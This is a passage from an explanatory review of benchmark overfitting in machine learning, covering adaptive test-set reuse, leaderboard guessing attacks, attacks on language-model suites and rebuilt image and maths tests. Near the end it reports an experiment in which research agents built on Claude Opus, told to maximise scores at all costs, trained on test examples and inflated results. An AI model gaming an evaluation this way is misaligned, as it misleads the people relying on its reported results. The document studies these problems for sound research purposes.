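Testing on unseen games exposed the weakness of DISCO, a method that tries to identify the objects on the screen. It did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones. Over all 55 games, it scored significantly lower than a simpler method called BASS on 48 and higher on only five. Harder test games probably don't explain the drop, since the other methods played the same games and held up better.

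In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that some later researchers had chosen their settings using the entire suite, and that others had tuned them separately for each game. They warned that methods could overfit a standard suite of only 60 games, and recommended returning to the split. By then hundreds of papers had used the games, so a researcher who keeps to the split can still pick a method because earlier papers report that it does well on the test games.

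Machado and colleagues also described a weakness that all the games shared. Each game started in the same state and always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a program could get a high score by memorising a good sequence of moves without learning to react to the screen. Testing on sixty games with different rules and pictures did not prevent this. They addressed it by adding "sticky actions" to the environment, which sometimes repeat the program's previous move instead of the one it has just chosen.

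### Suites for language

Language researchers took up the same idea. GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine tasks in English, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. It ranked systems by their average score. The organisers withheld the test answers but published a score for each task. In 2019 the best systems scored above GLUE's human baseline, and a harder suite, SuperGLUE, followed.

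HELM, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2022, tested 30 language models on 16 core scenarios and measured accuracy as well as qualities such as robustness and fairness. It summarized each model's results as the share of head-to-head comparisons the model won, averaged over the scenarios. Like Demšar's ranks, this prevents one extreme score from deciding the result, though a model's figure can change when other models are added.

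Neither suite followed the Atari researchers in reserving some tasks for tuning and others for testing. Every task counted towards the result, and although the tasks were varied, developers knew the whole list in advance.

### No method is best on every problem

One theoretical objection rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, associated with the computer scientist David Wolpert. According to these theorems, no method does better than any other on average if all possible problems are equally likely. For example, when a program has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and must predict the next one, half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so a program that continues the pattern will be right exactly as often as one that always breaks it. The objection is that a suite of datasets cannot measure general competence if no such competence exists.

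Hernández-Orallo replies that real problems come from physical laws, living creatures and human activities. This makes regular patterns far more common than pure noise, so a program that exploits regularity will do better on them. The theorems therefore do not rule out methods that are better on average for the problems people actually have, but they show that success on a suite is weak evidence of success on problems unlike those in it.

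The first premise also allows a competent system to lose on some tests. In the first Atari results, no method did well on all the games. Competence has to improve a system's own score wherever it is relevant, but a rival may still have a better technique for a particular game.

### A specialist need not be general

Thorough testing on one job might seem enough for a system that has only that job. A program that reads chest X-rays, for example, does not need to play chess well.

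But the datasets can all test the same job. The X-ray program can be tested on pictures from several hospitals, whose machines and patients differ, and a program that has learned the quirks of one hospital's machine will then do badly on pictures from the others. Demšar mentions medical databases on the same disease from different institutions as a case where even a plain average makes sense, because the scores are comparable. The suite should be as wide as the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work, which follows from the distinction Whiteson and colleagues draw between fitting and overfitting. They add that even a narrow range normally contains more than one environment, because a program that learns would have nothing to find out if there were only one.

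### Choosing the datasets and the average

Langford warned that a researcher who is free to choose the datasets can often choose the winner. Demšar simulated this by repeatedly drawing ten of 40 UCI datasets to compare two algorithms, with an adjustable bias towards datasets that favoured one of them. The stronger the bias, the larger the difference between the algorithms appeared, although neither had changed. He remarked that doing this in a real study would be considered cheating. Hernández-Orallo similarly argues that when researchers select 10 or 20 UCI datasets themselves, the average performance they report may be closer to best-case performance. Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues address the same problem in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*.

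Authors cannot pick favourable datasets if the datasets come from a fixed list or a random draw. A random draw need not distort the results. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024) looked for small subsets of a large benchmark that would rank methods in the same order as the whole. Random selection over 10,000 trials worked best, even for methods that had played no part in the selection. A greedy procedure that builds the subset one dataset at a time did not work well. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) makes a broader comparison of random draws with rules that group similar datasets or pick very different ones. But these methods aim to reproduce the ranking on the full benchmark, so if developers have overfitted that benchmark, a faithful subset will reproduce the effects of that overfitting too.

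The method of averaging scores can also decide which system wins. Whiteson and colleagues illustrate this with temperatures. If one ignores the units, the average of −32 °C and 130 °F is 49, and the average of −10 °C and 100 °F is 45. After converting everything to Celsius, the second pair has the higher average. Scores from different games or datasets can be just as incompatible, though the mismatch is harder to see.

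In the Atari tests, a single game distorted the average. Bellemare and colleagues put the games on a common scale by comparing each score with those of trivial players, such as one that always presses the same button. In the game Zaxxon, the trivial players scored at most 2 points, while a method called LSH scored 3,365. That one result was so large on the common scale that LSH seemed far better on average. Its advantage disappeared in the median, and another method, BASS, beat it on 36 games and lost to it on 17.

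Using the median or ranks prevents such accidents, provided the researcher chooses the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, the researcher could choose whichever rule gives the best score. Publishing the full table lets readers check whether the winner depends on the rule, but it also gives developers feedback on each dataset.

Researchers also often tune their own algorithm carefully but run the older one with its default settings, a practice that Eamonn Keogh called "crippling the strawman", according to Drummond in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*. The new algorithm may then win on all 20 datasets without being any better. Adding datasets makes this false result more convincing, and only tuning the older algorithm equally well would expose it.

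### Benchmarking as a ritual

Drummond and Japkowicz object to the practice's effect on research and compare benchmarking to an addiction. They describe a standard procedure in which researchers estimate accuracy on many UCI datasets, run a statistical test, and count wins, losses and draws. Readers and reviewers then trust the conclusion because the researchers followed the procedure. Drummond and Japkowicz could not agree on a solution, so they wrote much of the paper as a debate between two voices, "Revision", which would improve the existing procedures, and "Reform", which would overhaul them.

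Reform argues that the datasets are not a sample of anything in particular. For instance, one UCI dataset of DNA sequences has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, whereas the ratio in real DNA is about 1 to 20. Testing on more of these datasets does not make them more representative, so Reform calls "more is better" a questionable adage. It also argues that research drifts towards whatever can be measured. Early researchers cared a great deal about whether people could understand a classifier's decisions, but interest declined, partly because nobody knew how to measure how understandable the decisions were.

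Revision replies that without careful tests researchers would waste years on attractive ideas that do not work. It gives the example of language processing, where brute-force statistics had beaten methods modelled on human thought. It also defends the UCI datasets as reflecting part of the real world, since most came from real applications, and notes that the collection keeps growing.

Reform's points count more against how people use the argument for many datasets than against the argument itself. Unrepresentative datasets can still expose a trick if they are unrepresentative in different ways, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well a system will do in a hospital or a bank. Knowing why a method works would help with both problems. If a researcher finds that a gain comes from the way one dataset's compilers cropped their pictures, they can predict that it will vanish elsewhere,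 without testing on ten more datasets.

Reform also suggests a program that generates altered versions of a real dataset, for example by adding noise or making some groups rarer. This would let researchers vary one condition at a time. It could also reduce the advantage developers get from knowing the tests, if the evaluator generated the versions after the developers had finished their systems.

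Drummond argued in his earlier paper that knowing the UCI datasets encourages people to write algorithms tuned to them. Revision doubts that an algorithm which does well on 30 such varied datasets could be overfitting them all, and calls this an open empirical question. The answer probably depends on how much the system can store. C4.5 has only a handful of settings and no room for a separate trick for each of 30 datasets. A large language model can store far more, and its developers can add training material for every dataset in the suite.

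## What statistical theory says about reusing one test set or many

Statistical theory can quantify sample overfitting. One test set can give accurate scores for a very large number of systems if their developers built them without seeing any scores on it. The guarantee is much weaker if developers look at each score before building the next system. In that case, adding datasets helps only if developers learn little about each one.

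### Systems fixed in advance

Suppose k systems already exist when somebody draws a test set of n examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that one system's test accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of the k systems is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small value δ and solving for ε gives

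error ≤ √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 examples, 1,000 systems and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their true values. The limit is 1.4 points for a single system and 3.0 for a million. The number of systems matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula.

The "true accuracy" here is accuracy on new examples from the same source. The formula therefore does not rule out distribution overfitting, and neither do the other results in this section.

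### Lucky results on shared datasets

Small errors can still produce false winners. *On Comparing Classifiers* (Salzberg, 1997) describes a study that compared 14 variations on some learning algorithms with a default classifier on 11 datasets, making 154 comparisons, each tested at the usual 5% significance level. If none of the variations differed from the default, the study would still report an average of 154 × 0.05 = 7.7 false findings. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 99.96%, and reducing that chance to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.03% for each comparison.

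Requiring success on several datasets helps against this kind of luck. A variation no better than the default has a 2.5% chance of a significant win on any one dataset, since half of the false findings are significant losses. Across 11 independent datasets, it has a 24% chance of at least one such win but about a 0.2% chance of at least three. This protection disappears if the author reports only the datasets with wins.

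Salzberg also warns about a whole community sharing datasets. If 100 researchers separately compare two algorithms that are equally good on average, about five will find a significant difference by chance. Those five will publish, while the other 95 move on to something else.

In drug research, other scientists can check a finding by repeating the study on new patients, but repeating an experiment on a fixed dataset with the same settings gives the same numbers, including any effect of chance. Salzberg added that every adjustment a researcher makes while tuning an algorithm is another experiment, so someone who tries ten combinations of settings needs a significance threshold ten times as strict. A survey he cited found that only three of 43 neural-network studies in leading journals had used separate data for tuning.

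### Why adaptive reuse breaks the bound

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a system that does not depend on the test examples. Adaptive reuse breaks this condition.

A score on 10,000 questions can take 10,001 values, and the developer might build a different second system in response to each. After two scores there are about 100 million possible third systems. A guarantee has to cover every system the developer might have built, because the test examples influence which one the developer builds. For ten submissions, k in the formula rises from 10 to about 10,001⁹, and the limit on the error rises from 1.7 points to 6.6. For 1,000 submissions the limit is 68 points, which is too large to be useful.

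According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019), the worst-case error in measured accuracy after k submissions to a test set of n examples grows as √(k/n) if each submission can depend on earlier results, and as √(log k / n) if it cannot. With adaptive reuse, a hundred times as many submissions can therefore make the error ten times as large.

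### Scoring 69% by guessing

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how easily a contestant could produce errors of this size. In its example, a competition has yes/no questions with hidden answers and publishes the score of every submission. The contestant submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that scored above 50%, and then submits the most common answer to each question among them.

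A slightly stronger version also uses the submissions that scored below 50%, by reversing all their answers. With 1,000 questions and 400 random submissions, it works out as follows:

1. A random submission gets 500 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000 / 2 = 15.8. Its average distance from 500 is √(2/π), or about 0.8, of a standard deviation, which is 12.6 questions.
2. Once the contestant has reversed the losing submissions, each submission gets 512.6 questions right on average. On any given question it is right with a probability of about 51.26%.
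3. In a vote among 400 such submissions, the right answer gets about 205 votes and the wrong one 195, an average lead of 10.1. The lead varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about √400 = 20.
4. The majority is right whenever the lead is positive. An average of 10.1 is 0.505 standard deviations above zero, so this happens on about 69% of the questions.

As a formula, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

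expected score = Φ( √( 2k / (πn) ) )

The contestant knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions. If he had reported the best of his 400 random submissions, he would have scored about 55%. For 401 systems fixed in advance, the formula at the start of this section limits the error to 7 points, but the final submission's score is off by 19. A single adaptive step is enough to produce this error, since he could have prepared all 400 random submissions before seeing any score.

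Blum and Hardt's original version, which discards the losing submissions, would reach about 64%. Feldman and colleagues instead weight each submission according to its score. In this example, weighting each vote by how far its submission's score is from 50% would raise the result to about 74%.

Real developers start with a good system, so they are unsure of fewer answers. Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit ImageNet's 50,000 test images, starting from a classifier that was right about 75% of the time. Their best attack chose only among the few categories the classifier rated most likely for each image, and gained about 3 percentage points with 5,000 submissions. They also proved that fitting a test in this way takes more submissions when each question has more plausible answers. ImageNet's 1,000 categories may be one reason it has lasted so long.

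### Ten datasets with separate scores or one average

Suppose a suite has ten datasets, each with 1,000 yes/no questions. Every submission answers all 10,000 questions, and the contestant again makes 400 random submissions.

If the organisers publish a separate score for each dataset, the contestant can choose which submissions to reverse on each one. The calculation for a single dataset then applies to all ten. The same 400 submissions bring the score on every dataset to about 69%, so ten datasets are no harder to fit than one.

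If the organisers publish only the pooled average, the suite behaves like a single test of 10,000 questions. A random submission's score is now about 40 questions away from 5,000 correct answers, or 0.4 percentage points, so each vote has only a 50.4% chance of being right. The right answer leads by 3.2 votes on average, and the standard deviation is still 20, so the lead is 0.16 standard deviations. Since Φ(0.16) is 0.56, the final submission scores about 56%. Reaching 69% would take 4,000 random submissions.

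With per-dataset feedback, a contestant can get good results on all ten datasets by pure guessing, although such results would normally be strong evidence of competence. Hiding the separate scores reduces the inflation from 19 points to 6. This reduction doesn't depend on the variety of the datasets, because one dataset with 10,000 similar questions would give the same protection. Sample overfitting depends on how many examples are used to calculate each published score. Variety helps against distribution overfitting, which cannot occur here because the contestant never looks at the questions.

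Publishing only an average also has drawbacks. Users cannot see which tasks a system is good at, and rankings by average score can be unstable. Hiding the individual scores also achieves little if the test answers are public, because a developer who has the answers does not need to infer them from scores.

### Publishing less

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard they call the Ladder. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score, and the contestant learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

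This defeats the guessing attack because records become rare. Each record set by luck takes more luck to beat, so only about log k of k random submissions will set one. The contestant learns almost nothing about the rest and so has few submissions to combine.

The general proof also relies on counting. With a margin of 5 points, the published score can improve only about 20 times. A list of when it improved, and to what, describes everything the contestant has learned. There are far fewer such lists than sequences of exact scores, so one guarantee can cover every list. The resulting error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the contestant uses. This bound is weaker than the square-root bound for systems fixed in advance. In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt improved the exponent from 1/3 to 2/5 by adding random noise.

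Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a simulated competition with 4,000 leaderboard questions. The error grew rapidly with the number of submissions on a leaderboard that published every score, but on the Ladder it stayed within the range they expected from the luckiest of the random submissions. They also rescored a real machine-learning contest on Kaggle, using its 1,785 valid submissions. The Ladder changed the positions of only two or three of the top ten, so honest contestants would have lost little. But that contest had shown little overfitting in the first place.

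Rounding the scores does not stop the attack unless the rounding is coarse. With 4,000 questions, the attack works if the published scores are accurate to within about 1.6 points. Kaggle published scores to five decimal places. Contestants can also get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

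Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes another remedy, in which developers can query the test set only through a differentially private algorithm. The algorithm typically adds random noise to its answers so that no single example affects them much. This reduces the worst-case error from √(k/n) to roughly k^(1/4)/√n, according to Feldman and colleagues. For a fixed accuracy, the number of test examples then has to grow in proportion to √k instead of k. Even with noise, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient method can accurately score more than about n² adaptively chosen submissions. The Ladder avoids this limit by not scoring every submission.

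### Many ways of being best

The Ladder works because a single ranking has few records. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, asked what happens when a benchmark has several criteria, such as the datasets in a suite, and users can weight them as they like. Adapted from one of their examples, here are the error rates of three systems, submitted in order:

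| System | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

B improves on A's average score but C improves on neither, so the Ladder would publish no new score for C. But C is the best system so far for a user who cares only about dataset 2, so an organiser who wants to serve every user has to release information about C too.

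With more datasets, more systems can each be the best under some weighting of the datasets. Allouah and Duchi call the length of the longest sequence of systems in which each beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting the "frontier capacity". They prove that it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. In a simulation with 36 criteria, they constructed 4,096 systems that were each best under a different weighting. With a test set of 2,000 examples, changing the weighting each time led to more than four times the error of using a single fixed weighting.

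Their main theorem concerns a leaderboard on which a developer submits a system in each round and a user asks for a weighting. The organiser replies with an estimate of the best true score so far under that weighting. All k replies must be accurate to within a fixed error, with a fixed probability of failure. The number of test examples this takes depends on the number of criteria:

- If the number of criteria is fixed, it grows in proportion to log k.
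- Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k, it grows in proportion to √k.

Between these two cases, the penalty for adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. The natural logarithm of a million is only about 14, so the penalty can become large without an enormous number of criteria. But the theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so it doesn't show whether a suite of ten or fifty datasets has too many.

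The proof uses a sequence of submissions, each the best so far under the weighting requested with it. The developer builds into each submission a small component whose average value she wants to know. Because each submission is the current best, she can always work out that value from the organiser's reply. She can therefore use the leaderboard to answer any series of questions about the test data, choosing each question in light of earlier answers. In the worst case, answering k such questions accurately is known to require about √k examples. The same requirement holds if the organiser publishes only the name of an approximately best system, and even if everybody fixes the weightings in advance.

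The requirement depends heavily on whether users can mix the criteria. If they can ask about only one criterion at a time, the requirement reaches the √k level only when there are about k criteria. The error on each dataset can fall by a fixed margin only a limited number of times, so ten datasets allow only about ten times as many record scores as one. A table of the best score so far on each dataset would therefore be fairly safe. But many leaderboards publish every submission's score on every dataset, which lets anyone compute the ranking under any weighting, so the pessimistic result applies to them.

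Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a submission's scores, with added noise, only if the submission clearly improves on the best result under some weighting of the criteria. This method achieves the log k growth when the number of criteria is fixed.

### Attacks on four language-model suites

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the problem arises at realistic sizes by attacking four suites whose organisers had published every model's result on every question. They divided the questions into a reused part that supplied the feedback, a held-out part for checking, and a small third part used only to choose the models for the attack. They then took two existing models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", each of which sends every question to one of the two models at random. Scoring a router took little computation because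 the models' answers were already on record.

They compared two kinds of feedback. With aggregate feedback, the attacker saw a router's average score only if it set a new record. With richer feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless some earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. The attacker then combined the promising routers by majority vote, as in Blum and Hardt's attack. The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench, a suite whose organisers regularly replace its questions, and 32,768 to each of the others.

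| Suite | Score gap, richer feedback | Score gap, aggregate | False winners, richer feedback | False winners, aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The score gap is the largest difference, at any point in a trial, between the best published average on the reused questions and the best average on the held-out questions. The table gives the value that this gap exceeded in a tenth of the 250 trials. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the suite's real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out questions. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial.

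Much of the difference comes from how much information the attacker received. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw the task scores of about 1,018 routers on average with richer feedback, but only about two average scores with aggregate feedback. On HELM Lite, the attacker learned almost nothing about the random routers from aggregate feedback, so the 2.0-point gap there must be nearly all ordinary sampling error. The gaps in the table therefore somewhat overstate the attack's effect.

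Aggregate feedback still produced false winners in 76% of trials on LiveBench, where the reused part had only 204 questions. Requiring a clear improvement before releasing anything helped more with aggregate feedback than with richer feedback. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin reduced the rate of false winners to 8.4% with aggregate feedback but only to 66.8% with richer feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but also withheld real improvements.

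Allouah and Duchi caution that ordinary development may differ from their attack. Companies do not normally develop models by submitting 32,768 random mixtures of two older ones. The experiments show that somebody could exploit the detailed scores, but not how often developers do so unintentionally. To find out, researchers would need to trace which comparisons influenced later models and test whether the gains persist on fresh examples.

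### Ordinary development and automated research

Some evidence comes from AI systems that do the development themselves, since researchers can record every step. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a small language model try to improve a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and an automatic rule selected which to keep based on scores on a fixed test set. The researchers used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check which changes were real improvements.

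With rules like those in current self-improving systems, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes did not help or made the program worse. But the final scores overstated the total improvement by less than half a point, and the real improvement under the most successful rules was about seven points.

Sun and colleagues' own rule, designed for adaptive reuse, returned only its decisions to the language model and required stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grew. It accepted no false improvements. Neither did a simpler rule that corrected only for the number of comparisons, so the result does not show that adaptive reuse had caused the earlier false improvements. The simpler rule was much stricter, though, and with 2,000 test examples it improved the program by only 2.4 points, compared with 7.0 for Sun and colleagues' rule.

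The same inflation can occur when developers tune a prompt on benchmark questions and report the winning prompt's score. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose freezing a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splitting a separate pool of questions, using one part to choose a prompt and the other to measure the result. They tested eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that reporting the winner's score could change whether tuning appeared to beat the default prompt.

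Blum and Hardt suggested one reason heavy reuse has often done little harm in practice. Researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. Allouah and Duchi's results weaken this explanation for benchmark suites, where a developer can respond to improvements on many different tasks.

Another explanation, from Bertran, Roth and Wu's *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), is that successful training recipes are short. A recipe might specify a type of network, its size, an optimiser and a few settings. If a few words can describe it to an expert who has never seen the test scores, the recipe can contain very little information about the particular test examples.

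They tested this with research agents built on Claude Opus, which developed models for eight tasks, including classifying images and modelling language. In one experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat their previous best. On all eight tasks, they matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, scores on the reused and held-out data differed by at most 1.9 points.

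With so little feedback, the formula for systems fixed in advance becomes useful again, with the number of possible feedback histories in place of k. Fifty submissions with seven improvements allow about 14 million histories. With 5,000 test examples, the formula then limits the error to about 4.7 points, even though the agents chose each model in light of earlier results.

In another experiment, agents with full scores developed the models, and a fresh agent received only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words). Its model matched the original to within 5%, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The researchers also gave the original agents the test examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Many of those agents trained on the test examples, and in 38 of 102 cases the score was more than 10% better than on held-out data. A fresh agent with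 a description of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the result in all 38 of those cases, because a short recipe cannot contain the thousands of test answers that a model can store by training on them.

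## Fresh and altered versions of well-known tests

Researchers can check whether years of tuning have overfitted systems to a benchmark. They make a new version of the test, run existing systems on it without changing them, and compare the scores and rankings with the old ones.

The comparison can reveal different problems depending on how the new version differs from the old. If a test consists of 1,000 daytime photographs of dogs from one website, new daytime photographs from the same site will expose only sample overfitting. Night-time photographs will also expose a system that relies on daylight. Neither set will expose a system that relies on something all the photographs share, such as a dog in the middle of the picture.

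Scores also fall when the new version is harder, so researchers need a control, such as people who take both versions or systems whose developers had no chance to fit them to the old one.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rebuilt

In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs, trucks and ships, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

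They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took new pictures from the same larger collection, matched the keywords within each category, and had two of the team's graduate students take the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each category, using instructions derived from the original ones. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet test had 10,000. The team ran classifiers from a ten-year period on them, including some methods from before neural networks became dominant.

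| System | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

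Across all the systems, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. In an earlier trial on CIFAR-10 alone, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had found drops of 4 to 10 points for a range of neural networks.

Comparing systems suggests that overfitting did not cause these drops. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original ImageNet test and by 28.2 on the new one, so the benchmark-specific gain was −1.8 points. If years of tuning to the original test had produced the later scores, the newer systems' lead should have shrunk on the new test. On average, each point of improvement on the original test came with 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of systems also hardly changed. Recht and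 colleagues concluded that the drops probably came from slightly harder images, and that adaptive reuse of the original tests had caused little overfitting.

### Were the new images simply harder?

The figure of 1.7 may make the newer CIFAR-10 systems look better than they are, because a harder test usually lowers a score of 98% by fewer points than a score of 86%.

Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that allows for this. Each system has a skill s, each image has a difficulty, and the system is right with probability Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

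accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to each accuracy gives the quantity in the large brackets. If the new test has a higher μ and the same σ, this quantity should fall by the same amount for every system. The three CIFAR-10 systems in the table fit this closely. The best one falls from 2.14 to 1.70, VGG from 1.48 to 1.03, and random features from 1.06 to 0.62, so each loses about 0.45, although their drops in percentage points are very different. The four ImageNet systems lose between 0.31 and 0.36. The change of test therefore seems to have affected newer systems about as much as older ones, so there is still no sign of growing overfitting.

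Recht and colleagues concede that tuning on the original test set could also explain a drop common to all systems, if it lowered every system's score on new data by about the same amount, however much tuning was done. Their experiment would not detect this. A new test drawn at random from the same pool as the original would show whether this had happened, because the two tests would be equally hard apart from chance differences. The researchers knew of no such set for either benchmark.

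They did show that the scores are sensitive to the choice of images. For each photograph they recorded the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its category, and they used these shares to assemble three versions of the new ImageNet test. With the photographs that workers picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower when every photograph had a share of at least 70%, and 11.8 points lower when the shares matched those of the original images. All three versions had correct labels. Accuracy differed about as much between the versions as between the best and worst neural networks developed after AlexNet.

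The version with matching shares should have been as hard as the original, but it was harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a reason in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only about ten workers judged each new photograph, so the measured shares were partly luck. Most photographs in the pool were poor examples of their category, so those that reached the required share had more often been lucky than unlucky. Their true shares were therefore lower, on average, than those of the original images. After correcting for this, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

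Recht and colleagues also tested people as a control, in a small experiment on CIFAR-10. People did about as well on the new images that were hardest for classifiers as on the original images, so the new images were harder for classifiers but not noticeably harder for people. A user would want to know about that weakness, but every system shared it, so the progress from one system to the next is still real. Researchers who later rebuilt SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, also found no evidence of overfitting from reuse.

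### A second test set in every Kaggle contest

Machine-learning contests on Kaggle come close to having the control that ImageNet lacked. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that contestants usually see their scores on one hidden test set during the contest, and a different one decides the final ranking. If the organiser splits the data between the two sets at random, neither is systematically harder, so a difference between a contestant's two scores must come from luck or overfitting.

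In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in more than a hundred contests. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although contestants had submitted entries repeatedly and had an incentive to raise their public scores. The contests involved many kinds of data and scoring rules, so the result is not specific to image classification.

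Some contestants do overfit. In a contest with nearly 2,000 participants to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had said it was "playing" the public leaderboard, adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. The curve of its public scores had a sharp peak that the private curve lacked. *Kaggle Chronicles* presents the contests with the largest average gaps between public and private scores. These extreme cases show that large gaps can occur, but the broader comparison by Roelofs and colleagues suggests that they are uncommon.

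A fresh test has to be large enough to detect the gap. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a check on a search benchmark's public leaderboard. The organisers had every entrant run extra queries and used 45 of them as a private test. When they repeatedly resampled these queries, the public leader ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the scoring rule. This could be a sign of overfitting, but 45 queries, compared with 5,793 in the public test, are too few to separate close competitors reliably.

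The Kaggle results come from contestants who saw their scores but not the answers. A contest also lasts only a few months, and contestants cannot accidentally train on its hidden test examples. The results are therefore weak evidence about a benchmark whose questions have been on the web for years.

### Why similar models do less harm

In theory, adaptive reuse can do much more damage than these studies found. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) suggested that one reason for the difference is that competing models are similar. The paper found that ImageNet classifiers gave the same predictions much more often than their accuracies alone would imply, as did models from large automated searches over settings. It also proved that such similarity tightens the guarantee on a reused test set.

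In the earlier example of 20 equally good versions of a system, each right 70% of the time, the best score on 400 questions was typically about four points too high. That figure assumed the versions make mistakes independently, in which case exactly one of any two versions is right on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the questions.

Now suppose that any two versions differ in this way on only 10% of the questions. Most of the luck is then shared by all 20, because an easy set of questions raises every score together, and picking the best version gains nothing from shared luck. The luck that differs between versions shrinks to √(10/42), or about half, of its earlier size, so the best version will beat the average by about two points instead of four.

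Similarity between models limits only the gain from choosing among them, and would not prevent a model from memorising test answers. It also makes a shared weakness harder to notice, because models with the same fault will all lose points on a new test and keep their ranking.

### New problems in school mathematics

Unlike ImageNet classifiers, which learned from a known set of photographs, language models learn from an enormous amount of web text that may include the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this in GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write more than a thousand new problems without help from language models. The new set, GSM1k, matched GSM8K on measures such as the number of steps in a solution, the size of the answers and how often people solved the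 problems.

Scores fell by up to 8 points in the final version of the paper, compared with up to 13 in the first draft. Several model families scored lower at almost every size, while the scores of many leading models fell very little.

The human results are the most useful control, because if people find both sets equally hard, greater difficulty is a poor explanation for an 8-point drop. The leading models are a weaker control, because slightly harder arithmetic might barely affect a strong model's score. The drop was also linked to memorisation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to lose more on the new problems, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. A correlation of that size means other causes, such as training on similar problems, could also have contributed.

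Even the models whose scores dropped the most could solve many unseen problems. Overfitting had inflated their scores but did not account for most of their ability.

### Do rankings survive better than scores?

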